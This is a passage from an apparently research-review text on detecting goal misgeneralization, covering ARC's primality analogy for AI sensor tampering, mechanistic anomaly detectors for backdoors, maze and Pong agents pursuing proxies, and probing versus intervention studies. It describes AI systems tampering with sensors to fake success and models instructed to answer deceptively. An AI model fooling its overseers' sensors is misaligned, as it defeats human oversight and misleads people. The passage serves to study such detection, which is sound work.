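It passes because of a coincidence. If a prime $p$ doesn't divide $a$, then $a^{p-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by $p$. For the three factors of 561, $p-1$ is 2, 10 and 16, and all of these divide 560:

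$$560=2\times280=10\times56=16\times35.$$

So $a^{560}$, as a power of $a^{p-1}$, also leaves a remainder of 1, and multiplying by $a$ gives $a^{561}\equiv a$ modulo each of the three primes. If $p$ divides $a$, both sides leave a remainder of 0. Since 561 is the product of these different primes, the congruence also holds modulo 561.

A prime $n$ satisfies the same rule, that no prime factor $p$ repeats and $p-1$ divides $n-1$ for each one, but trivially, because its only prime factor is $n$ itself. (If repeated factors were allowed, 9 would satisfy the rule, since $p-1=2$ divides 8, yet 9 fails the test with $a=2$.) Primes and Carmichael numbers therefore pass the test by different mechanisms. ARC maps them onto sensors as follows.

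| Primality | Sensors |
|---|---|
| $n$ passes the Fermat test | The sensors show smiling human faces |
| $n$ is prime | The people are there and happy |
| $n$ is a Carmichael number | Someone has tampered with the sensors |
| A search for a passing $n$ with some further property | A search for a workable plan that leads to smiling faces |

Ordinary experience would rarely show the difference between being prime and always passing the Fermat test. Below 10,000 there are 1,229 primes and only 7 Carmichael numbers, so more than 99% of the numbers that always pass are prime. But if an AI system has to find a number above 7 that always passes and is divisible by 7, no prime qualifies, and the smallest number that does is $1{,}729=7\times13\times19$. Similarly, a search for plans with good sensor readings may end in tampering if the real task is harder than fooling the sensors.

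A causal test on a network that had learned the Fermat test would not find a feature for "prime". The network would do the same kind of multiplications for the composite number 561 as for a prime, and overwriting an intermediate result would generally spoil the answer in both cases. However well investigators understood the calculation, they could not tell from it whether a number that passed was prime or a composite like 561. ARC likewise concludes that interpretability cannot help if there is no efficient way to recognise tampering.

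### Why better tests weaken the example

For prime numbers, an efficient way to tell does exist. The Rabin–Miller test relies on the fact that only 1 and −1 give 1 when squared modulo an odd prime. It starts from $a^{n-1}$ and keeps halving the exponent as long as the result is 1. With $n=561$ and $a=2$, the remainders are:

| Power | $2^{560}$ | $2^{280}$ | $2^{140}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder on division by 561 | 1 | 1 | 67 |

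Squaring 67 gives $4{,}489=8\times561+1$, so 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561 but is neither 1 nor −1. No such root exists modulo a prime, so 561 must be composite. With a random $a$, the test detects any odd composite with reasonably high probability.

The weaker test may even produce the evidence itself. One standard way of computing $2^{561}$ uses the exponents 35, 70, 140 and 280, so 67 would be among the intermediate results. An investigator who recorded every activation would have the proof that 561 is composite, but would need to know the fact about square roots to recognise it.

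ARC's author still thinks the example matters, because someone has to find the better test. There is no obvious automatic way to turn the Fermat test into a stronger one, and mathematicians knew the Fermat test long before they found better ones in the 1970s. Training might produce a network that uses the weak test, while more training and human study might both fail to produce the strong one.

### The 20% estimate

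ARC most hopes that an efficient procedure exists for telling apart any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms. The author gave perhaps a 20% chance that some formal version of this claim is true and is enough to rule out sensor tampering.

The main argument for the claim that distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished efficiently is that its author knew of no function with two clearly distinct mechanisms and no known efficient way to tell them apart. It would also be odd if a hidden structure could affect a calculation's result without being detectable. But the claim covers every possible circuit and would have consequences for number theory and many other fields, so it is unlikely from the start. The lack of a counterexample is weak evidence while nobody can say precisely what counts as a distinct mechanism. Some calculations also reveal that a structure exists without finding it, as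 when a primality test shows that a number is composite without finding its factors.

The author also wants the discriminator to be learnable. One way to achieve this would be a general method for specifying the stronger primality test with fewer extra parameters than the Fermat test needs. Learning the stronger test should then be about as easy as learning the Fermat test, though this is not guaranteed, because one problem can be harder for gradient descent than another of similar size. The author thinks it would be hard to find a method that could rediscover 1970s mathematics without any facts about numbers.

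This does not imply an 80% chance that tampering will be undetectable, because one exotic function could refute a claim about all circuits even if no trained network resembled it. ARC cares about such functions because it wants methods that work in the worst case. The author thinks it would be extremely weird for an AI system to tamper with sensors competently while in some sense not knowing that it was doing so. Even if the claim is false, the problem may stay manageable for a long time, possibly up to fairly superhuman systems. Developers could also make sensors so robust that fooling them is harder than doing the task, though the author finds it frightening to depend on that.

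### Detectors in practice

Experiments can show how well existing detectors separate mechanisms in trained networks, though they cannot prove the general claim. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained language models to answer accurately when a prompt began with one name and to follow an unreliable rule of thumb when it began with another. A simple detector distinguished the two behaviors without labels, with an average score of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance, according to EleutherAI's *MAD research update*. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston et al., 2025) tested many kinds of detectors on models of this kind. Some separated normal from anomalous answers well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks.

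*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) introduces a method that measures how strongly each new input is linked to a small set of reference inputs through the network's parameters. On a benchmark of backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model, the method had an average effectiveness rating of 0.93 across seven attacks and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. Preliminary evidence suggests that it can also distinguish several anomalous mechanisms within one model, which is closer to what ARC needs than flagging an input as unusual.

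A detector's failure doesn't show that the difference is unrecoverable, because a better detector may find it. But the successes involve deliberately planted anomalies, and detectors may do worse on tampering that nobody planted.

### What behaviour leaves open about preferences

Even complete knowledge of what an agent does is not enough to determine what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this for the problem of inferring human preferences, but the mathematics applies to policies in general. They split a policy $\pi$ into a reward function $R$, which represents what the agent values, and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour:

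$$p(R)=\pi.$$

For any reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ from it. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs $\pi$. More observation doesn't help, because the theorem holds even when the observer knows the policy in every situation.

The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin may want the wall and plan well. It may also want the coin and plan badly, or hate the wall and plan so perversely that it always does the worst thing by its own standards. To make the last case exact, let $-p$ be the planner that treats a reward $R$ as $p$ would treat its opposite, so that $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$. Then

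$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi.$$

Choosing the simplest explanation would not reliably pick out the sensible one, because reversing both signs takes very little extra code and so the perverse explanation is about as simple. Another absurd explanation, that the agent values nothing except taking the actions it takes, is among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that any explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than these, because it has to specify the agent's biases in detail. They think people judge one another's preferences using shared *normative assumptions* about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

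The definitions of goal misgeneralization contain assumptions of this kind. Shah and colleagues' capability condition excludes an agent that wants the coin but is very bad at getting it. Calculating Langosco and colleagues' path probabilities requires assuming how well an agent plans.

Examining a network's internals rules out some explanations, provided that the parts of an explanation have to match parts of the network. A network that stores an action for every situation looks different inside from one that scores possible outcomes and picks the highest. But if an investigator finds the second kind, with a feature that is high for the coin, and shows that raising the feature draws the agent to the coin, two readings remain. The feature could stand for how good the coin is, in a network that picks the best outcome, or for how bad it is, in a network that picks the worst. Every activation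 and causal weight is the same on both readings. Preferring the first means assuming that a system wants what it steers towards, which no measurement of the network can establish.

This ambiguity matters less for separating a goal from a proxy, because both readings predict that the agent will go to the coin, and designers mostly need to know whether its decision depends on the coin or the wall. The theorem matters more when people have seen a policy act in only some situations and use a supposed goal to predict what it will do in others. The hypothesis that the policy seeks the wall and the hypothesis that it seeks the coin but plans badly can both fit the recorded behaviour yet predict different moves in a new level, so the prediction depends on how competent people assume the policy to be.

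## Whether trained policies represent goal and proxy separately

An intervention can distinguish the goal from the proxy only if the network represents them separately. Much of the evidence on whether trained policies do this comes from the maze in which a mouse looks for cheese.

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks on the maze task, one for each size of the top-right region where the cheese could be. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the network trained with a 5-by-5 region. When the cheese is outside that region, this network sometimes takes the mouse to the cheese, the intended goal, and sometimes to the top-right corner, the proxy.

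### Predicting where the mouse will go

Mini and colleagues first studied only the network's behaviour. They ran it in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 where the cheese lay outside the training region and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a point they call the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be 71.4% accurate.

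A statistical model predicted whether the mouse would go for the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, using three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese as each distance grew. Its choice therefore depends on the maze, though the model didn't fully predict it. The distance between the cheese and the corner contributed most to the model's accuracy, which fell to 75.9% without that distance but by less than a percentage point without either of the others.

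The effect of the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese is odd, because a good planner would ignore it. Walls can make nearby cheese a long walk, and only the number of steps affects how soon the reward arrives. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing the cheese nearby triggers the network to pursue it. Their comparison of 13 networks only partly supports this, since the effect was absent in three and reversed in one. The distance from the cheese to the corner had an effect in the same direction in all 13.

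None of this shows how many goals the network represents. A network could behave the same way if it had a single internal estimate of how promising each part of the maze is, and both cheese and closeness to the corner raised that estimate.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues compared these grids across mazes with the cheese in different places and picked out 11 channels whose high values moved with the cheese.

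They then replaced the activations in those channels with activations from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the action changed in 11%. The same-place condition controls for everything else that differs between two mazes, such as the walls, so the gap is good evidence that the policy uses the cheese position encoded in these channels. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry some other information that affects the mouse's moves.

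The effect looks weaker on a second measurement. Across every open square in 30 mazes, the substitution changed the action probabilities by an average of 1.26% when the cheese positions were unrelated and 0.88% when they matched. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. Only the cheese-tracking channels were sensitive to the cheese's position, but most of their effect on this measure came from something else. Decision squares are probably the better test, since the average includes many squares where the choice of move is fairly clear.

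The researchers also manually set one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to a large positive value. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This shows that a signal in one channel can be enough to redirect the policy. The edit didn't work everywhere, and it worked less well the further the target was from the route to the top-right corner.

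To measure how well such edits work, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and calculated how likely the mouse was to walk straight to each target. If the shortest path has $t$ steps, and $\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$ is the probability of taking the correct step from the $i$-th square, their score is

$$P=\Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}.$$

This is a typical probability per step, so paths of different lengths can be compared. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, editing channel 55 gave an average of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. The gain compounds over a path. If each step on a ten-step path had these probabilities, the chance of walking it without a detour would rise from 1.3% to 2.6%.

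Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits that they did not find. The edits may also have been less effective because a single high value only crudely copies the pattern that real cheese produces in the same 11 channels. Copying the full pattern from a maze with cheese at the target, and scoring it the same way, would help separate these explanations. Under either explanation, someone who ablated only channel 55 would probably underestimate the cheese's causal effect, because the other channels would still carry its position.

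### Why the mouse still goes to the corner

The proxy can outweigh a goal feature that affects every decision, as in the two-feature policy. In the maze, the mouse often goes to the cheese instead of the corner, but less often when the cheese is far from the corner. In the substitution experiments, when the copied activations came from a maze with cheese near the corner, the mouse went to that location. It ignored the location when the cheese was far from the corner, much as it often ignores real cheese there. The network still represents the distant cheese, so the mouse's failure to go there must arise at least partly from how later layers use that information.

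Mini and colleagues also tried to adjust the network's pursuit of the cheese and of the top-right corner independently. They computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations without the cheese from its activations with it. Subtracting this vector as the network ran made moves towards the cheese much less likely in 100 mazes, and the mouse often behaved as if the cheese were not there. They computed a "top-right vector" from the difference in activations when they altered a maze so that its reachable top-right point was higher. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner. Applying both changes together produced both effects, although the researchers had expected some interference.

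This is evidence of some separation, but neither edit that would correct the policy worked. Adding the cheese vector did not increase cheese-seeking, and subtracting the top-right vector did not reduce corner-seeking. Mini and colleagues also identified no set of channels for the corner comparable to the 11 for the cheese. The corner may be harder to find by their method because every maze has one, so they couldn't compare activations with and without it.

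A later analysis of the same network, focused closer to the output, first compared two mazes that differ by one wall, so that the path to the cheese leads up in one and right in the other. The activations of channel 121, in the last convolutional layer, differed strongly between them. Across many mazes, their sum tended to be high when the path to the cheese led up. In mazes like those in training, when the sum was above 30, the cheese was almost certainly up, and the mouse went up. In mazes with a similarly high sum but the cheese placed differently than in training, the mouse still went up 95% of the time, although this usually did not lead to the cheese.

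The proposed mechanism is that many such channels each favour a particular action, and the final layers add up their contributions. A channel may be active because a move leads to the cheese or because it leads to the corner, and the mouse makes the move with the largest total. If this is right, an investigator with only the training mazes could reasonably have labelled channel 121 "the cheese is up", when "go up" would have been more accurate. Goal and proxy would be partly separate halfway through the network but share channels near its end. A large causal weight for one of those late channels would then be weak evidence of what the mouse was pursuing.

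In a test of this, a policy with channel 121 modified ran in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, compared with 40% for the original policy. The difference is too large to put down to chance, but it's limited evidence for the mechanism because the mouse starts at the bottom left, so almost any change that made it less inclined to go up might have helped it find the cheese. A stricter test would include mazes where the cheese is far from the top-right corner and the way to it leads up. The modified policy still failed in nearly half of the mazes, as one would expect if other channels contribute to the same error.

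The corner might also be a step on the way to the cheese, in which case the policy would have one goal and a bad route. Trim and Grayston (2024) tested this in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* by putting the mouse in the top-right corner, where a policy with that single goal should turn towards the cheese. The policy gave less than 10% probability to moving left, towards the cheese, and about 51% to moving down. In another maze, where the mouse could go up or take a step left that brought it closer to its destination, it chose left with 96% probability, so it wasn't just going up. These results come from individual mazes, so they make the single-goal explanation less likely but don't rule it out.

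### The Pong agent that followed its opponent

In the maze, the goal feature was present but sometimes outweighed. An agent may also barely use the intended cue. In Pong, a simple video game of table tennis, the player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The program moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a small delay, so the correlation between the height of that paddle and the height of the ball is above 99%.

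Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, discovered the resulting shortcut using agents they designed to be readable. These agents receive a list of objects and their positions, calculate relations such as distances, and choose an action with a decision tree. The tree for Pong used the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers think this may be because the ball flickers, which makes the opponent's paddle the more reliable guide.

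When the opponent was hidden but went on playing, the scores of the readable agents fell to the level of random play, as did those of ordinary deep networks that learn from pixels. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the picture that matter to a decision, had marked the ball and both paddles for the deep networks, so anyone relying on the maps would have concluded that the agents were using the right objects.

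Hiding a paddle also gives the agent a picture unlike any in its training, and this alone could cause some of the drop in performance. A second variant avoids this by keeping everything visible but freezing the opponent after it returns the ball. The agents had trouble with that version too, so the shortcut is the more likely explanation.

The readable agents receive the ball and the opponent as separate inputs, so Delfosse and colleagues could easily remove the opponent, which was the proxy. Agents trained without that input learned to play both the ordinary game and the version with the hidden opponent. This doesn't show that a pixel-based network represents the ball and the opponent separately. The tests on pixel-based networks changed the game but did not directly edit the activations, so they don't show whether the networks gave little weight to a separate ball feature or had no usable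 ball feature.

In a 2025 follow-up with a broader claim, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues tested trained agents on modified versions of 15 Atari games, most of them easier than the originals. In one, the player has to cross a road on which the cars no longer move. People who had practised the original games for 10 to 15 minutes improved on 13 of the 15 and got worse on two. The agents mostly got much worse. Even the most robust type of deep network lost more than half of its score on 10 games.

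The researchers conclude that deep agents consistently rely on shortcuts. They can identify the cue in Pong, but in the other games a lower score alone doesn't show whether an agent is competently following a proxy or has lost its skill in an unfamiliar setting. The sphere-visiting agent that got stuck when researchers turned its view upside down is an example of lost skill.

### Goals in language-model agents

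A language-model agent usually gets its goal from a prompt, so any representation of that goal must form as the model processes the prompt. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, move through a grid to a goal square. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations, to identify what each square contained. The better probe was right for about 70% of squares and placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average.

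This probe was a small neural network, and a linear probe did much worse. Arghal and colleagues take this to mean that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly, in which case there might be no single direction for the goal's position that an investigator could ablate. That inference is doubtful, because the linear probe took the activations and a cell's coordinates as inputs and could only add up their contributions. It therefore had almost no way to pick out different cells in different grids, however simply the model encoded the goal's position.

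The researchers found the goal's position in the activations but could not easily use it to change the agent's moves. In preliminary experiments, they made a second version of the grid with the goal or the agent moved, then patched in activations from that version. Patching single layers had no effect at the markers that separate parts of the prompt, where their probes had read the map. Patching changed the agent's choices only when it covered all layers at once, either at the words describing the grid or at the word just before the action. But patching every layer at the grid words is close to giving the model a different grid, so that result does little to isolate a goal feature.

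*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar gap for how strongly an agent has committed to its next action. A readout from the activations near the end of the model's reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.77 with this commitment, but steering and transplanting the same activations did not reliably produce the intended action. Part of the correlation may reflect length, since a baseline that used only length reached 0.64. The failed interventions are hard to interpret because the researchers knew of no direction that steers this model, so they could not check that their method would have detected one.

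Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) made far more successful interventions in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model, lists of two to four small tasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They then searched for attention heads whose outputs would transfer the next task to a program in another language, and selected 122.

Summing these heads' outputs from just before a line of Python began, and inserting the sum into an unfinished C++ program, led the model to carry out the same task in C++ in 96% of cases. The C++ code differed from the Python, so the heads must encode something more abstract than the next few words. The 96% figure is somewhat inflated because the language model that judged the results also accepted partial implementations.

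Two further experiments showed the same kind of redundancy as the backup heads described earlier. When Sen Sharma and colleagues stopped nearly all other heads in the later layers from reading the task description, the model still did the task, so access through the 122 heads was largely enough. The model also did the task when they blocked only the 122 heads. Its success fell sharply only when they blocked a wider set of 250.

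The researchers also propose that the model works out what is left to do by repeatedly rereading its instructions and comparing them with the code so far. It doesn't seem to store its current task and carry it forward. When they changed what the 250 heads read at the prompt's task list while the model was writing code, it switched to the corresponding task from another prompt in about 94% of cases. Changing the heads' record of progress had the predicted effect in 57% of cases, compared with 3% for random heads, so there is weaker support for the claim that the model compares its instructions with the code so far.

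These experiments show that a language model can have a portable encoding of what it is about to do. They don't test whether it would represent a goal and a proxy separately, because each task was stated in the prompt and no other cue was correlated with it. The grid-world study comes closer to testing this. Its agent sometimes encountered a key that opened nothing, and it picked up the key in 17% of runs. When two equally short routes led to the goal, it took the one with the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress from text about games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. They did not look for a feature that represents the key, so this competition is still a hypothesis about the agent's behaviour.

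### One goal or a mixture

In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) trained agents in a simple environment where the designers could specify only some of the possible goals explicitly. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals. Dorn and colleagues propose that subtle features of the environment act like unintended instructions, selecting which goal an agent pursues. They often could not explain the choice. The maze network is easier to explain, since three distances predict most of its choices.

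A simple way to describe such a policy is to let the weights in its score vary with the situation $x$:

$$s(x)=w_g(x)\,g(x)+w_p(x)\,p(x).$$

For the maze network, $g$ is the pull of the cheese and $p$ is the pull of the corner, and $p$ becomes stronger relative to $g$ as the cheese gets further from the corner. These two terms only summarise the behaviour, because nobody has found $p$ as a separate feature and several channels contribute to $g$. But they fit the evidence better than a single goal of reaching either the cheese or the corner. The Pong agents are closer to having a single proxy, at least in the original game. The coding model's current goal changes whenever it finishes a task.

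Causal weights measured only in the training mazes would therefore be misleading, because the cheese there is always near the corner, where the network is most likely to pursue it. An investigator could find a large weight for the cheese channels, label them correctly, and still wrongly expect the mouse to go to cheese far from the corner.

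## Whether interventions are better evidence than correlations

Arghal and colleagues could read the goal's position from their grid-world agent's activations, but patching those activations in single layers did not change the agent's moves. Perhaps the agent never used that copy of the information, or perhaps the patch was a poor test. Interventions give better evidence than probes about what a policy uses, because they change its computation instead of only observing it. But an intervention can also put the network into a state it never reaches on its own, which makes the result hard to interpret.

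### Why a successful probe does not show use

Researchers train a probe after the network has finished training, and the probe's training does not depend on how the network uses its activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the problems this causes.

A probe may succeed because the property correlates with something else, as the coin does with the wall in CoinRun. Or the network may represent the property without using it. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers gave a linguistic property the same value in every training example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the trained models' activations.

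The probe may also have learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. To check, researchers can train the same probe on a control task with random labels, which it can only memorize. If it scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones, its success is weak evidence about the network. This gap tends to be smaller for non-linear probes than for linear ones.

Researchers have also edited the activations that probes identify, with mixed results. One group used a probe's gradients to adjust a language model's activations, and the model got better at making verbs agree with their subjects. Another group repeatedly trained linear probes for a property and removed each direction they found. Removing some properties that probes had read accurately made little difference to the model's predictions. These results are compatible if models use only some of the properties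 that probes can decode, but a probe's accuracy cannot show which ones.

### A network that counts shapes

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probes and patching in a vision transformer. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and keeps a vector of activations, called a token, for each one. An extra CLS (classification) token collects information from the whole image, and the network uses this token to produce its answer. Huang and Chang trained a 12-layer network to count the black shapes in images containing one to ten of them, and it was perfectly accurate on training and test images.

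They then took pairs of images, such as one with a square and a rectangle and another with only the square. They copied one token at a time from one run into the other, at each layer in turn, and measured the logit for "two" minus the logit for "one". They also trained linear probes to read the count from single tokens.

| Token | Probe's accuracy on the count | Effect of copying the token |
|---|---|---|
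| Shape, early layers | Low | Changes the answer if it adds or removes a shape |
| Shape, middle layers | Weak but rising | Changes the answer |
| Shape, final layers | Above 90% | None |
| CLS, middle layers | Above 90% | None |
| CLS, final layers | High | Changes the answer |

The middle-layer result for shapes is the strangest. Copying the square's token from the two-shape run into the one-shape run changed the answer from one to two, even though the square is in both images. The token must carry information about the rest of the image, although a probe recovers the count from it poorly. With more shapes, copying moved the answer towards the other image's count but often not all the way. For example, when the other image had three shapes, copying the rectangle's token changed the answer from one to two. Huang and Chang found the same general pattern in 20 image pairs.

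The model takes its answer from the CLS token, so information in the shape tokens can't affect the answer once attention stops copying it there. This explains the final-layer result. When an experimenter changes the CLS token in the middle layers, later layers still write to it and may overwrite the change. Huang and Chang propose roughly this account but call it preliminary.

The evidence that a token can be decodable but inert is stronger than the evidence that a token can have an effect without being decodable. Each probe was trained on only about 750 vectors of 768 numbers each, so more data or a different kind of probe might have found the count in the middle layers too. All the results come from one small network. Still, an investigator who tested only the most decodable tokens would have missed the ones that mattered in the middle layers.

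### A truth probe broken into features

In September 2026, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a language model in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively and gave it factual statements to label "True" or "False". A known probe direction separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance.

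The researchers ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE first by alignment with the probe direction, then by the gradient of the logit for "True" minus the logit for "False" with respect to each feature's activation. The two rankings shared two of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. The researchers then ablated sets of 16 features and measured how many answers changed and how far the probe's reading moved.

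| How they chose the 16 features | Answers changed | Relative shift in probe reading |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the probe, combined with activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Alignment with the probe only | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Output gradient only | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| At random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features best aligned with the probe moved the probe's reading three times as far as removing the features high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. It also removed more than twice as much of the activation (13.9% of its length, compared with 5.7%), so the size of the edit does not explain why it changed fewer answers. The model's answers remained valid throughout.

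The top row of the table supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title. Tiwari and colleagues chose the features in that row by how much each contributed to the probe's reading, without using the model's answers. That set had the largest effect, close to the 18.1% they got by removing the whole probe direction. The mistake was to rank features by alignment alone, since a feature can be well aligned with a probe but rarely active. The gradient ranking has the same flaw because, unlike attribution patching, it leaves out how much the activation changes.

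The ablations also don't settle whether the features represent truth or a general tendency to answer "True". In one run of 800 statements, ablation changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", which Tiwari and colleagues take as a sign of consistent causal control. But the model had originally answered "True" 710 times and "False" only 90 times. Ablation therefore changed 12.1% of the "True" answers and 4.4% of the "False" ones, a much smaller imbalance than 86 to 4.

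There may not even be a single answer to which features a probe relies on. Tiwari and colleagues set aside a second probe, a logistic regression, because its top 30 features depended on how strongly they penalized large weights during training. The overlap with the unpenalized version's top 30 fell from 0.62 to 0.07 as the penalty grew, while training accuracy stayed at 98% or higher.

### Whether features have the effects their labels imply

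When people label an SAE feature by the passages that activate it, the label is also a correlation. It describes when the feature is active but not what it does. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two separately for 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma-2 models.

For each feature, they projected its direction onto the model's vocabulary and listed the 20 words it most favoured. A feature's *input score* is the share of its most activating words that are on this list. Its *output score* measures how strongly the model favoured the highest-ranked word on the list when they amplified the feature while the model read the neutral words "In my experience,". Few features scored high on both. High input scores were typical of early layers and high output scores of late layers, while features in the middle layers tended to score low on both.

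One early feature responded to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it moderately had no relevant effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". A late feature that favoured "hair" had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

Arad and colleagues kept only features with high output scores, which raised their SAE result on AxBench, a steering benchmark where SAEs had done poorly, from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. They also report a two- to threefold improvement, but that is relative to the lower SAE scores that the benchmark's creators had published. The output score is itself a small steering test, so they improved steering by adding an intervention to feature selection.

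A feature can also fail when its direction is exactly right. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy network whose true features were known, 22 of them well represented. He matched each true feature to the closest direction in the dictionary and accepted matches with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, where 1 is perfect. In a well-trained SAE, all 22 features had a match, but two of the matches were inert, because the SAE feature was never active when the true feature was present. Their similarities were 0.9997 and 0.9998. In a deliberately degraded SAE, 3 of 18 matches were inert. (The abstract's figure of 77% includes many pairs that fell short of 0.90.)

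The two matches in the good SAE were inert because the network had put pairs of features on the same line, pointing in opposite directions, as a network may do when it has more features than dimensions. The SAE learned one direction for each pair, and since SAE activations cannot be negative, that direction was active for only one of the two features. Ablating it therefore did nothing to the other feature, but pushing its activation below zero still produced that other feature in the output. Bal also tested an SAE for the small language model GPT-2, where 7 of 83 concepts had a good match and one of those was inert, but seven matches are too few to estimate a rate for real models.

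Researchers can label features by their effects from the start. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, steered each candidate feature up and down and had another language model describe how the text changed. At most of the positions they studied, they first dropped features that depended on exact wording. For instance, they changed "You are" to "You're" in the prompt and checked that a feature remained active often enough. But they steered at twice each feature's highest recorded activation, so a label could describe an effect the feature never has in ordinary use.

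### States that no input produces

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined how far three common interventions push activations outside their natural range: adding the average difference in activations between two kinds of input, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and swapping a learned subspace between two runs. All three produced activations that differed measurably from those of real inputs.

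Some of these departures are harmless. Later layers may not respond to the direction that changed, or the intervention may create a new combination of values but leave each value on the same side of the threshold the network uses. The second case matters for ambiguous data, where reversing only the proxy always creates a new combination. An unfamiliar combination therefore does not by itself invalidate a test.

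A departure is harmful if it activates part of the network that real inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues build a small example network with three units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The network adds the three outputs and chooses class A if the total is above zero. Each class has two typical states. The experimenter adds the average difference between the classes to both class-B states.

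| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The network now classifies both class-B states as class A, as the experimenter hoped. But it classifies the first that way entirely because of unit 3, which is inactive in all four natural states. Someone who looked only at the classifications would think they had found how the network recognises class A.

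The harm may also stay hidden until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, the network chooses a third class, C, only if a separate signal is above 1. After the intervention, a signal of 0.75 is enough. An experimenter who tested only weaker signals would miss this side effect.

Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any unit that becomes active under the intervention but never does naturally, moving the altered activations back into the natural range, and looking for changed outputs across many contexts. For methods that learn which subspace to swap, they also propose adding a penalty for the distance between an altered activation and the average of natural activations with the same intended values. In a synthetic task with ten classes, the penalty brought altered activations closer to natural ones (from 0.043 to 0.024 on their measure of divergence) and barely changed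 the intervention's success rate (98.1% to 97.7%). Subspaces learned with the penalty also worked better on classes left out of training.

This remedy has two weaknesses for detecting a proxy. It needs natural activations with the intended combination of values, but ambiguous data contains no example with the goal present and the proxy absent. It also assumes that an average of natural states is natural, which the three-unit example shows can be false. Moving the first altered state back among the two class-A states puts it halfway between them, where all three units output zero. The suspicious activation disappears, as Grant and colleagues report, but the network doesn't classify the halfway state as A either. Mean ablation can have the same problem.

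Grant and colleagues say they have no reliable way to identify harmful departures, so they treat any departure that can affect later layers as potentially harmful. Their harmful cases are hand-built, and nobody knows how often trained networks behave this way. This uncertainty justifies running the checks, but it is a weak reason to discard interventions altogether.

### Redundant copies and oversized pushes

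Ablating a feature can understate its importance if the network has another copy. Suppose the two-feature policy from earlier stores its proxy twice, as $p_1$ and $p_2$. It might add the copies or use whichever is larger:

$$s=0.2g+0.9p_1+0.9p_2 \qquad\text{or}\qquad s=0.2g+1.8\max(p_1,p_2).$$

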